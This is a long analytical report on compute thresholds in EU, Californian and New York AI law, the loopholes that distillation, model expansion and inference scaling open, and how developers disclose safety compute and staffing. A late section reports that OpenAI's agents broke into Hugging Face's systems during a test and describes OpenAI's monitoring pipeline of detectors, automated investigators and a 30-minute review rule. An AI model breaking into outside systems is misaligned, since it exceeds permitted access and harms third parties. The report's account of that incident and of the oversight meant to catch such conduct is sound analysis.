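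If Larkfield planned in January to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it had nothing to report. If it committed in June to generating the synthetic data, it knew then that the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two weeks began in June, whether or not the computation had started. Its notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how Larkfield reached it.

The provider can argue at the same time that its model should not be in the systemic-risk class, normally on the grounds that it is less advanced than the leading models. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on safeguards to make its case, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigated risks still poses them. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission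 has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes proportionally more compute, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for companies that modify larger models.

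If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The original provider's figure is therefore valuable to the modifier. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and isn't classified as having systemic risk, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the modifier knew the total, but 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 90 times lower, if it didn't know the total and couldn't estimate it.

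The new provider's duties cover only its modification, such as documentation of the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is also classed as having systemic risk, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission thought in 2025 that few modifications would be large enough yet for these rules to apply. The rules don't cover further training by the original provider, because the compute from that training is added to the same model's cumulative total.

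### The American definitions

The main American definitions use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. This threshold goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results for models above 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or above 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. It didn't specify which training activities to count. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed but only about 51,000 at their 8-bit speed.

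The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses the same number with a fuller definition. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, and it has no formula, margin of error or equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

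A company becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 when it starts a training run intended to use that much compute. But most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, initially defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost was more than $5 million. Compute cost included only the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates on the day training started.

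A definition in dollars depends on the price of compute as well as the amount used. At 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million hours on H100s. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and the model is covered, but if the price falls to $1.40, the same run costs $98 million and the model is no longer covered.

That version never took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law applies from 1 January 2027. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model in almost the same words as SB 53 and no longer has a separate clause for distilled models. It also defines a large developer by the $500 million revenue test instead of by compute spending. Morrison Foerster's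 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as narrowing the group that has to meet the additional obligations.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | Threshold | What the total includes | Method of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with guidelines | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | Pre-training, fine-tuning, private synthetic data | Free choice, within 30% |
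| SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | None given |
| RAISE Act, amended | Applies from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as SB 53 | None given |
| RAISE Act, original | Replaced in March 2026 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or $5 million for distilled models | Final training run only, for the cost | Average cloud prices, for the cost |
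| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Not specified | None given |

Larkfield's model, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but would reach only 11 percent of the American threshold.

### Reviews of the thresholds

These numbers may change. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a developer whose biggest run takes 10²⁴ FLOP will reach 10²⁵ in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold will gradually cover companies no longer near the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act under Article 51(3) of the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while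 work on the criteria for systemic risk and on energy reporting had a lower priority. Anyone applying the 10²⁵ figure will need to check whether a delegated act has since changed it.

California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. But it can only make recommendations to the Legislature. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

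### Staff and safety resources

None of these laws defines a safety team, sets a minimum for safety spending or prescribes a way to count safety staff. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that signatories can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to regulating resources. Signatories commit to giving the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute, and to giving model evaluation teams adequate compute and staff. The code doesn't quantify "appropriate" or "adequate", or require signatories to report what share of their resources goes to this work. Larkfield could argue that it met the standard with either 90 safety researchers or the 200 people in its wider count.

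SB 53 does define one group of employees by their safety responsibilities. A "covered employee" is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths or injuries after model weights are stolen or a developer loses control of a model. The definition is meant to protect whistleblowers, so developers don't have to publish how many covered employees they have. It depends on what people do, whichever team they are on. Larkfield's security engineers would probably qualify if they protect model weights, while moderators who deal only with fraud and harassment probably wouldn't. Contractors and fellows might not be covered because the law uses the word "employee".

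The same provision could still lead a developer to count its covered employees. The developer has to inform them of their rights, either through workplace notices or by writing to each of them once a year and obtaining an acknowledgement. A developer that wrote only to covered employees would need a list of their names, and the length of that list would be a headcount under a legal definition. It could instead write to every employee and avoid having to decide who is covered.

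The original RAISE Act would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The amended version, like SB 53, has a more general requirement that they describe their internal governance practices. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, but they don't have to state how many people or how much compute they devote to it.

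If a large developer puts a resource commitment in its framework, both states can enforce it. The developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. Suppose Larkfield's framework promised that safety researchers would make up 10 percent of its staff. If Larkfield later widened the definition to include security and moderation staff, this would probably be a material modification, and it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Breaking the promise could cost up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. These rules give a company some reason to keep its promises vague, or to put them in a blog post instead of the framework.

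### What the public can see

In the EU, providers give the Commission their FLOP estimate in the notification. Providers also include training compute in the technical documentation they keep, which the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and national authorities can ask to see. Confidentiality rules protect this material. Providers must publish a summary of the training data, but neither the Act nor the guidelines require them to publish their training compute. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to keep the technical documentation if they meet the exemption's conditions.

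Under California's SB 53, a developer has to know whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, but it does not have to publish the total or send it to the state. The public report on each new frontier model covers details such as its release date, languages, output types and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

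New York's rules on publication and confidentiality are similar. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, listing their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. It can decide what else the statement must include, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might be able to ask for compute or staffing figures without a new law, although the act's examples concern other matters, such as safety incidents.

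## What legal definitions of training compute leave out

Legal definitions of training compute count only certain activities, but a model's abilities can also depend on computing that isn't counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching rise in the count: fine-tuning, reusing older models, expanding a smaller model, and using more compute for each answer. Developers have ordinary reasons to use all four, often to save money. Pistillo and Villalobos call them potential loopholes because two equally capable models could end up on opposite sides of a threshold. The European Commission's guidelines, published after the paper in July 2025, close some of these gaps.

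### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later trains it further on general text with another 4 × 10²⁵. Neither run reaches the 10²⁶ threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁶. Executive Order 14110 left open whether to add them. Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as counting fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10²⁶. On that reading, the bill would have missed a model that crossed the threshold through fine-tuning.

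They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They derive the number from a scaling law, a formula that relates training compute to a model's prediction error. In the data behind that formula, the error varies by about 1 percent at random, so an improvement has to be about 2 percent before anyone can be confident that it is real. The compute needed for that is

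0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, or 14.4 percent more. Below this level they would ignore fine-tuning, because it is too common for regulators to track. At the end of 2024 the model repository Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

The 15 percent figure describes general ability, and some methods achieve much larger gains with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one such method greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

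The Commission closed this gap for a model's own provider by counting all of the provider's fine-tuning, however small. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act also count fine-tuning. One advantage of a minimum would have been that training a model to refuse dangerous requests would usually not add to the developer's compute total.

The EU's gap remains when a different company does the fine-tuning. If Larkfield trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds 2 × 10²⁴, its total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and it has to notify the Commission. If another company adds the same 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its own behalf, neither company has to notify, because the addition is 22 percent of the original compute and a modifier normally becomes a provider at one third. The 15 percent rule would have counted the addition. The Commission calls one third a "high threshold" in its *General FAQ* and chose it so that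 most companies that adapt models would not become providers.

### Reusing older models

If the law counts only a new model's own training run, it leaves out all the compute that produced the older model it builds on. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation, in which a new model learns from its parent's outputs, with two techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained system guides a new one that is learning the same task from scratch, and the new one may overtake it. In one experiment they cite, a student with several expert teachers matched a system trained without them in about a tenth as many steps. Reincarnation uses the results of earlier training to give a new system a head start. The reported savings were 10- to 15-fold for matching the earlier system and 2- to 5-fold for surpassing it.

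One proposed remedy is to cover any reused model whose parent is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the parent. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ in the United States.

Tenfold is at the high end of what their evidence supports. They infer it partly from distilled models that are up to ten times smaller than the models they were distilled from, but a model's size is not the same as its training compute. Their chart of distilled language models shows a saving of at most 60 percent, which would justify a threshold only 2.5 times lower. They also note that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings in compute.

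The Commission adopted neither remedy, and its guidelines don't mention kickstarting or reincarnation. A provider that starts from an older model's weights has to count the compute used to train them. But if the new model learns only from the older model's behaviour, the provider could probably leave that compute out, as it can in distillation.

An example shows how much depends on the parent. Suppose Larkfield trains a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It uses this model to generate 2 trillion tokens of private text and keeps half of them. It then trains a small model with 50 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, including the trillion it kept. The compute is

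- parent: 6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- generated text: 2 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- small model: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| What the small model's total includes | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training run | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Its own run and the generated text (the EU's list) | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus a tenth of the parent's training | 1.42 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
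| The same, plus all of the parent's training | 9.52 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Counting all of the parent model's training compute makes the small model's total 18 times as large, but neither total is a good guide to what the small model can do. The lower total leaves out the training run that produced much of its ability. The higher total would put it level with its parent, although a model with a twentieth of the parameters will probably be weaker.

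Counting the whole parent also means counting the same compute repeatedly when a developer trains several small models from it. If Larkfield trained ten, it would count the same 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP ten times. It could give each model a tenth, as in the third row, but then every model's total would fall when Larkfield trained an eleventh. Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy avoids this problem because it covers the small model on the grounds that the parent is above the threshold, without adding their compute together. But a company that trains on the outputs of someone else's model often won't know how much compute the parent took, so the rule would work only if the parent's provider disclosed at least whether it was above the threshold.

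In the example, Larkfield made both models, so the small one might legally be a version of the parent. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as taking into account both the original model's compute and the compute used for distillation when a model is a distilled variant. That reading is hard to reconcile with the annex, which excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". If another company had made the small model, this argument would not arise and the total would be 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

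### Expanding a smaller model

A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained by adding new parameters, which it may derive from the existing ones, and then training the result. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, enlarging a model this way saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute needed for the same performance. The 76 percent came from an image model, and the same method saved 39 percent on the language model BERT-Base. Today's largest models are thousands of times bigger than these, so the savings might be quite different.

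If a provider expands a smaller model and trains it further, a law that counts only the latest run leaves out the compute used to train the smaller model. Suppose the smaller model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the training after expansion took 5 × 10²⁴. The European Commission's guidelines would include both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the provider started from existing weights.

But expansion also reduces the compute needed, and no counting rule can include compute that was never used. If expansion halves the amount needed, Larkfield could match a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP while using, and accurately reporting, only 5.5 × 10²⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10²⁵ in the United States, or to 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ to allow for the largest savings. The Commission made no such adjustment.

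It is debatable whether the law should adjust for expansion. All better training methods save compute, and Heim and Koessler regard such gains as gradual progress rather than circumvention. A regulator that made this adjustment would have to decide how much compute each version of expansion saves, then do the same for every other efficient method. Erben and colleagues consider separate rules for each technique impractical because new approaches can appear in less than a year.

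### Using more compute for each answer

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by using more inference compute on each one. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or generate many answers from which a program picks the best. On one mathematics benchmark that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding the gains continue for longer, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

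Their proposal is to convert the extra inference into training compute. They take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and put its normal inference compute at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If the developer used 10¹⁴ instead, the increase would be 1,000-fold, worth about 100 times the training compute, and the model would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. (Their own example uses 10¹⁵, which is a 10,000-fold increase, though they describe it as three orders of magnitude.)

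Before the baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP could go into a law, the legal definition would have to fix the length of a normal answer. A model with 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion training tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to train and about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate one token. The baseline is therefore close to the compute needed for a single token, and an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would already count as a 1,000-fold increase.

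A legal definition that included inference compute would have to say whose inference counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that users can get better results themselves by sending the same prompt many times and choosing the best answer. Unlike training compute, which has one total per model, inference compute can differ with every customer and task.

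The EU guidelines do not close this gap. They count inference compute only when it contributes to training, so a provider must count the compute used to generate private text that it trains on, but not the compute used to generate the same text for a customer. The guidelines advise providers who argue that their model should not be in the systemic-risk class to describe the model's expected use of tools and how much text it can handle at once. The Commission would learn something about performance in use from this, but the procedure applies only to models whose providers have already had to notify it.

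Pistillo and Villalobos had two doubts about their proposal: the cost of extra inference might discourage developers from relying on it, and regulators might struggle to monitor the hundreds of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The first doubt has weakened, since by 2025 Erben and colleagues cited reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others.

### What a total for one model cannot show

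Even if lawmakers closed all four gaps, a compute total for one model would not show how much research went into it. The EU's total excludes exploratory experiments, and by the same reasoning providers could probably leave out a large failed run, unless they reused its weights.

Suppose Larkfield uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for R&D in year 1, including 9 × 10²⁴ for its new model's final training run. In year 2 it uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ for R&D, and the final run again takes 9 × 10²⁴. Its R&D compute has quadrupled and the final run's share has fallen from 30 to 7.5 percent, but both models have the same total training compute. The extra 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have gone to thousands of small experiments or to several failed attempts at a much larger model. The final run can also shrink from one generation to the next, as Epoch AI estimates it did between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

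There are good reasons to leave research compute out of a model's total. One experiment may improve ten later models, so its compute doesn't belong to any one of them, and counting failed experiments would make a model appear more capable. But research is also how developers learn to train better models with less compute. To judge how fast a developer is progressing, people also need to know its total R&D compute, which the EU, California and New York laws don't require it to report.

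A training total also doesn't show how many copies of a model are running. A model that ten researchers are testing can have the same total as one that runs 30,000 agents. Pistillo and his co-authors note that inference across all users can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. They add that more inference compute would let someone run many copies in parallel, for example in a cyberattack.

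### The case for a rough filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, but they accept that training compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk. They want a threshold to make companies study a model's risks. They think evaluations should then determine which safeguards the model needs, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Better measures, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, can't be used until a model has been trained. They also argue that the filter is hard to evade because, with a given design and training method, using less compute generally produces a less capable model.

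Pistillo and his co-authors similarly call a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want regulators to be able to update it. They accept that it will miss some dangerous models. MegaSyn, a small drug-design system, produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours after researchers set it to look for them. No practical compute threshold would cover systems like MegaSyn, so such systems need separate rules.

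Critics say compute thresholds are becoming a worse filter even for large general-purpose models. In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that many improvements greatly increase performance without adding to training compute, and that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what thresholds are for.

Pistillo and his co-authors cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the training compute needed for a given level of ability every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in June 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, would take about 10²⁴ by December 2026. A fixed threshold therefore soon stops covering models of a given ability. Leading models may still exceed it, because developers have tended to put the savings into larger training runs, according to Erben and colleagues. Inference scaling is a more serious problem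 for the threshold, since a developer could produce a leading model by using more compute to generate its answers, without a larger training run.

A compute threshold can also be too broad. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the EU's threshold covered too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. They also suggested a threshold that changes as the field advances, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

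Pistillo and Villalobos would instead lower the threshold for reused and expanded models to 10²⁴ FLOP. This would cover Larkfield's distilled model, which at 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the 10²⁶ threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend. Erben and colleagues want a short list of the most advanced models that a regulator has time to evaluate, while Pistillo and Villalobos want equally capable models to face the same rules. But if the distilled model turned out to be as good as the leading models, it would belong on the short list too, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it.

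EU law partly addresses this problem, because a model can be in the systemic-risk class based on its capabilities alone. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold therefore doesn't need to be perfect. But under the Commission's guidelines, a provider has to notify only if its model passes the compute threshold or is a sufficiently large modification of a model already in the class. If a distilled or inference-heavy model matched the leading models with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider would have the heavier duties but wouldn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to find the model some other way, even though Heim and Koessler consider alerting regulators to such models early one of the threshold's main purposes. The definitions in California and New York don't include a capability test.

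## What developers report about their own resources

Neither the EU nor California nor New York requires developers to publish their training compute or the size of their safety effort, so the public depends on what developers choose to release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose about their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which used new indicators in 2025 and added xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

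Missing data from the largest developers also distorts the published figures. According to Stanford HAI, reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but the frontier laboratories have stopped reporting theirs, so the apparent plateau applies only to developers that still report.

Some outsiders ask the companies directly. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 34 questions, of which 16 concern whistleblowing and 9 concern safety practices, frameworks and teams. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, grades companies from A+ to F, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came top. Readers cannot work out from a grade how many safety staff a company has.

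### Anthropic's week in July

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published one of the most detailed accounts that a developer has given of its own compute. The company proposed three measurements and gave a snapshot of each: how much of its AI R&D Claude performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures cover 13 to 20 July, and the other two snapshots are from August.

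For the first measurement, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26 percent is a share of work, so it can't be used as the share of compute that agents used in July.

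Safety work that week used about 6 percent of all AI R&D compute and about 12 percent of the agent-driven part. These shares put an upper limit on the size of the agent-driven part. If agents drove a share *a* of all R&D compute, their safety work used about 0.12*a* of the total. That can't be more than the 6 percent that all safety work used, so *a* was at most about half.

The percentages also imply that agents drove twice as large a share of safety compute as of all R&D compute. Suppose R&D used 100 units and agents drove 25 of them. Safety then used 6 units, 3 of them driven by agents, so agents drove half of the safety compute but only a quarter of the total. Large training runs may be one reason, because they use a great deal of compute without an agent in charge, which would lower the 6 percent but not the 12. The gap between the two figures gives a little evidence on whether automation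 speeds up capabilities more than safety, which Chan and colleagues want to know. However, it shows only where agents used compute in one week, not how much either kind of research advanced.

Anthropic counted all compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so how conservative these figures are depends on how much of that compute there was. Splitting it evenly would have raised the safety share from 6 to 11 percent if it was 10 percent of R&D compute, but only to 6.5 percent if it was 1 percent. The rule doesn't cover projects that mainly served safety but also made the model somewhat more capable. These would presumably stay in the safety total, whereas Dean and Larsen would move them out, so the 6 percent could be too high by their stricter standard.

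Anthropic cautions that some safety research needs people more than chips, Business Today also reports, so a low share of compute is hard to interpret. Suppose safety researchers are 20 percent of a company's research staff and use 6 percent of its R&D compute. Each then uses about a quarter as much compute as a colleague in other research. If they are doing mathematics or reading transcripts, they may have all the chips they need. But the share would be the same if managers had refused their requests for more compute, as reportedly happened to members of OpenAI's safety team after the company's 2023 compute pledge. A reader would need to know how much compute the safety researchers requested to tell these situations apart.

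### How press accounts changed the figures

Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that Anthropic used 6 to 12 percent of its computing resources for "safety monitoring", and Scripps News gave the same range. Both accounts changed what the percentages measure and what they are percentages of.

Suppose Anthropic used 200 units of compute that week, half of it for R&D. By its own figures, safety work within R&D took 6 units. "6 to 12 percent of computing resources" would be 12 to 24 units, or two to four times as much. The two percentages also don't form a range, because the 6 percent applies to all R&D and the 12 percent to only part of it. Ghaffary added that the share depended on the type of research, which preserves some of the original meaning, but the Scripps News version says it depends "on the task".

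Using the word "monitoring" for the safety work in the compute figures changes the kind of work being described. Anthropic's examples of that work were research and testing. It reported its monitoring of agents under the second measurement, which covered how much activity the monitors reviewed, how quickly they reviewed it and how often they raised a concern. The post discussed agent oversight immediately before compute, which may explain the confusion.

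The 12 percent is more likely the safety share of agent-driven research, as Reuters, Infobae and Business Today all understood it. EconoTimes took it to mean that agents drove 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute, which arithmetic alone can't rule out, since this is below the limit of about half. The difference matters to anyone who wants to limit research by agents, because on the more likely reading the figures only show that agents used no more than about half of that compute.

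### What OpenAI's 20 percent measures

A month before Anthropic's post, OpenAI reported a larger percentage in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), estimating that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of the model repository Hugging Face during a test in July.

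The monitoring starts with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false; otherwise they should pause the activity. The cost therefore depends on how often the detectors raise an alarm as well as how much the model generates, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between workloads.

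OpenAI required this monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August, it also required the monitoring whenever Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, used tools. These requirements did not cover pre-training or most use of weaker models.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, including 15 for inference that it has to monitor. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring takes another 3 units, which is 20 percent of the monitored inference but only 2.9 percent of the new total of 103. If the developer extends monitoring to 45 units of inference, monitoring takes 9 units, and the rate is still 20 percent. Readers therefore can't tell from the rate alone how much a company monitors.

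eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first gives the overhead relative to the monitored workloads, but then describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even if a cluster did nothing but monitored inference, the monitors would take 20 units for every 100 units of inference, or a sixth of the cluster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, comes closer by applying the 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever the system covers. This still overstates the cost for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and the developer uses the results to update the parameters. Only the first step is inference, so if it takes half of a run's compute, monitoring adds 10 percent to the run.

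| Original figure | Work it covers | Total it refers to | How some accounts changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety research and evaluations | Compute for AI R&D, 13–20 July | Low end of a range for all computing (Ghaffary, Scripps News) |
| Anthropic, 12% | Safety work that agents drove | Compute for agent-driven R&D, 13–20 July | High end of the same range (Ghaffary, Scripps News); agents' share of R&D compute (EconoTimes) |
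| OpenAI, 20% | Monitoring | Inference that OpenAI monitors | A fifth of a computing cluster (eWeek) |

OpenAI's 20 percent covers monitoring and Anthropic's 6 percent covers safety research, so the figures don't show that OpenAI devotes more than three times as large a share of its compute to safety. OpenAI's figure would stay the same if it stopped all its alignment research. Anthropic also monitors its agents, and if it doesn't count that compute as safety research, it could double the monitoring without raising the 6 percent. If 30 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute went to monitored inference, monitoring would equal 6 percent of its R&D compute, but the two companies' figures would still describe different activities.

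OpenAI's measures also delayed work, which the overhead figure doesn't count. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure systems first. A pause like this can raise safety's share of compute without any additional safety work. If a developer normally uses 100 units for R&D, including 6 for safety, and pauses 40 units of other work, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6 to 10 percent, but its share of the available compute stays at 6 percent. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together, so it would help to decide beforehand whether the total includes idle chips.

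### Engineers who move, and agents

Staff figures are just as sensitive to definitions. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Its total headcount stayed the same, but the effect on a safety headcount depends on which of the three kinds of work count as safety. Many definitions would include security staff, but reliability engineers mostly keep a service running, and privacy engineers protect customers' data. If 50 people went to each, a safety headcount would rise by 150 if all three counted, by 50 if only security did, and not at all if it were limited to alignment researchers.

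The 150 engineers were at most about 3 percent of Anthropic's staff, based on figures from its prospectus. Mint reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206 percent on a year earlier, which implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives combined revenue of $5 billion for 2023 to 2025, so the last quarter of 2025 brought in at most about $2.5 billion. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore between $33 billion and $35.5 billion. At $6.6 million per employee, that implies a headcount of 5,000 to 5,400. If that was an average over the year, the company had more employees than that by August.

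How long the engineers stay matters too. If all 150 return to product work after six months, they contribute 75 FTE over a year, but a headcount would include either all of them or none, depending on the date. Reassigning them would also barely change a compute share like Anthropic's 6 percent, because their work isn't among the kinds Anthropic gave as examples of safety, and most of them probably need few AI chips.

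Anthropic's headcount doesn't include the roughly 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform. There were about six agents for every employee, but that ratio means little without a definition of an agent. The same count could mean that Anthropic starts 720,000 agents a day, if each runs for an hour, or 30,000 a month, if each runs for a month. An engineer who divides one job among ten agents also adds ten to the count instead of one, even if the amount of work is the same.

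Activity counts are a little more informative. Reuters reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August. That is more than 1,000 a day for each place on the platform, or at least one every 80 seconds. But a decision might be as small as opening a file, and a company could raise this count too by breaking work into smaller steps.

The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A headcount would then understate the labour at such a company by a factor of 100 to 1,000. To correct for this, a developer would have to say how much more its employees produce with AI, and people disagree about how to turn such a figure into research progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would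 take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed from Mythos, one of its Claude models. If the observed gain was fourfold, the estimate means that work would have to become 40 times as productive. The author guesses that making each researcher about five times as fast would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight times. Tadepalli's exponents, with compute held constant, give

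2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5

A fourfold gain in labour would therefore more than double the pace of progress in Tadepalli's model, but would fall well short of doubling it on Anthropic's estimate. Some of the disagreement is about what "productive" means, because employees who feel four times as productive may not finish research four times as fast.

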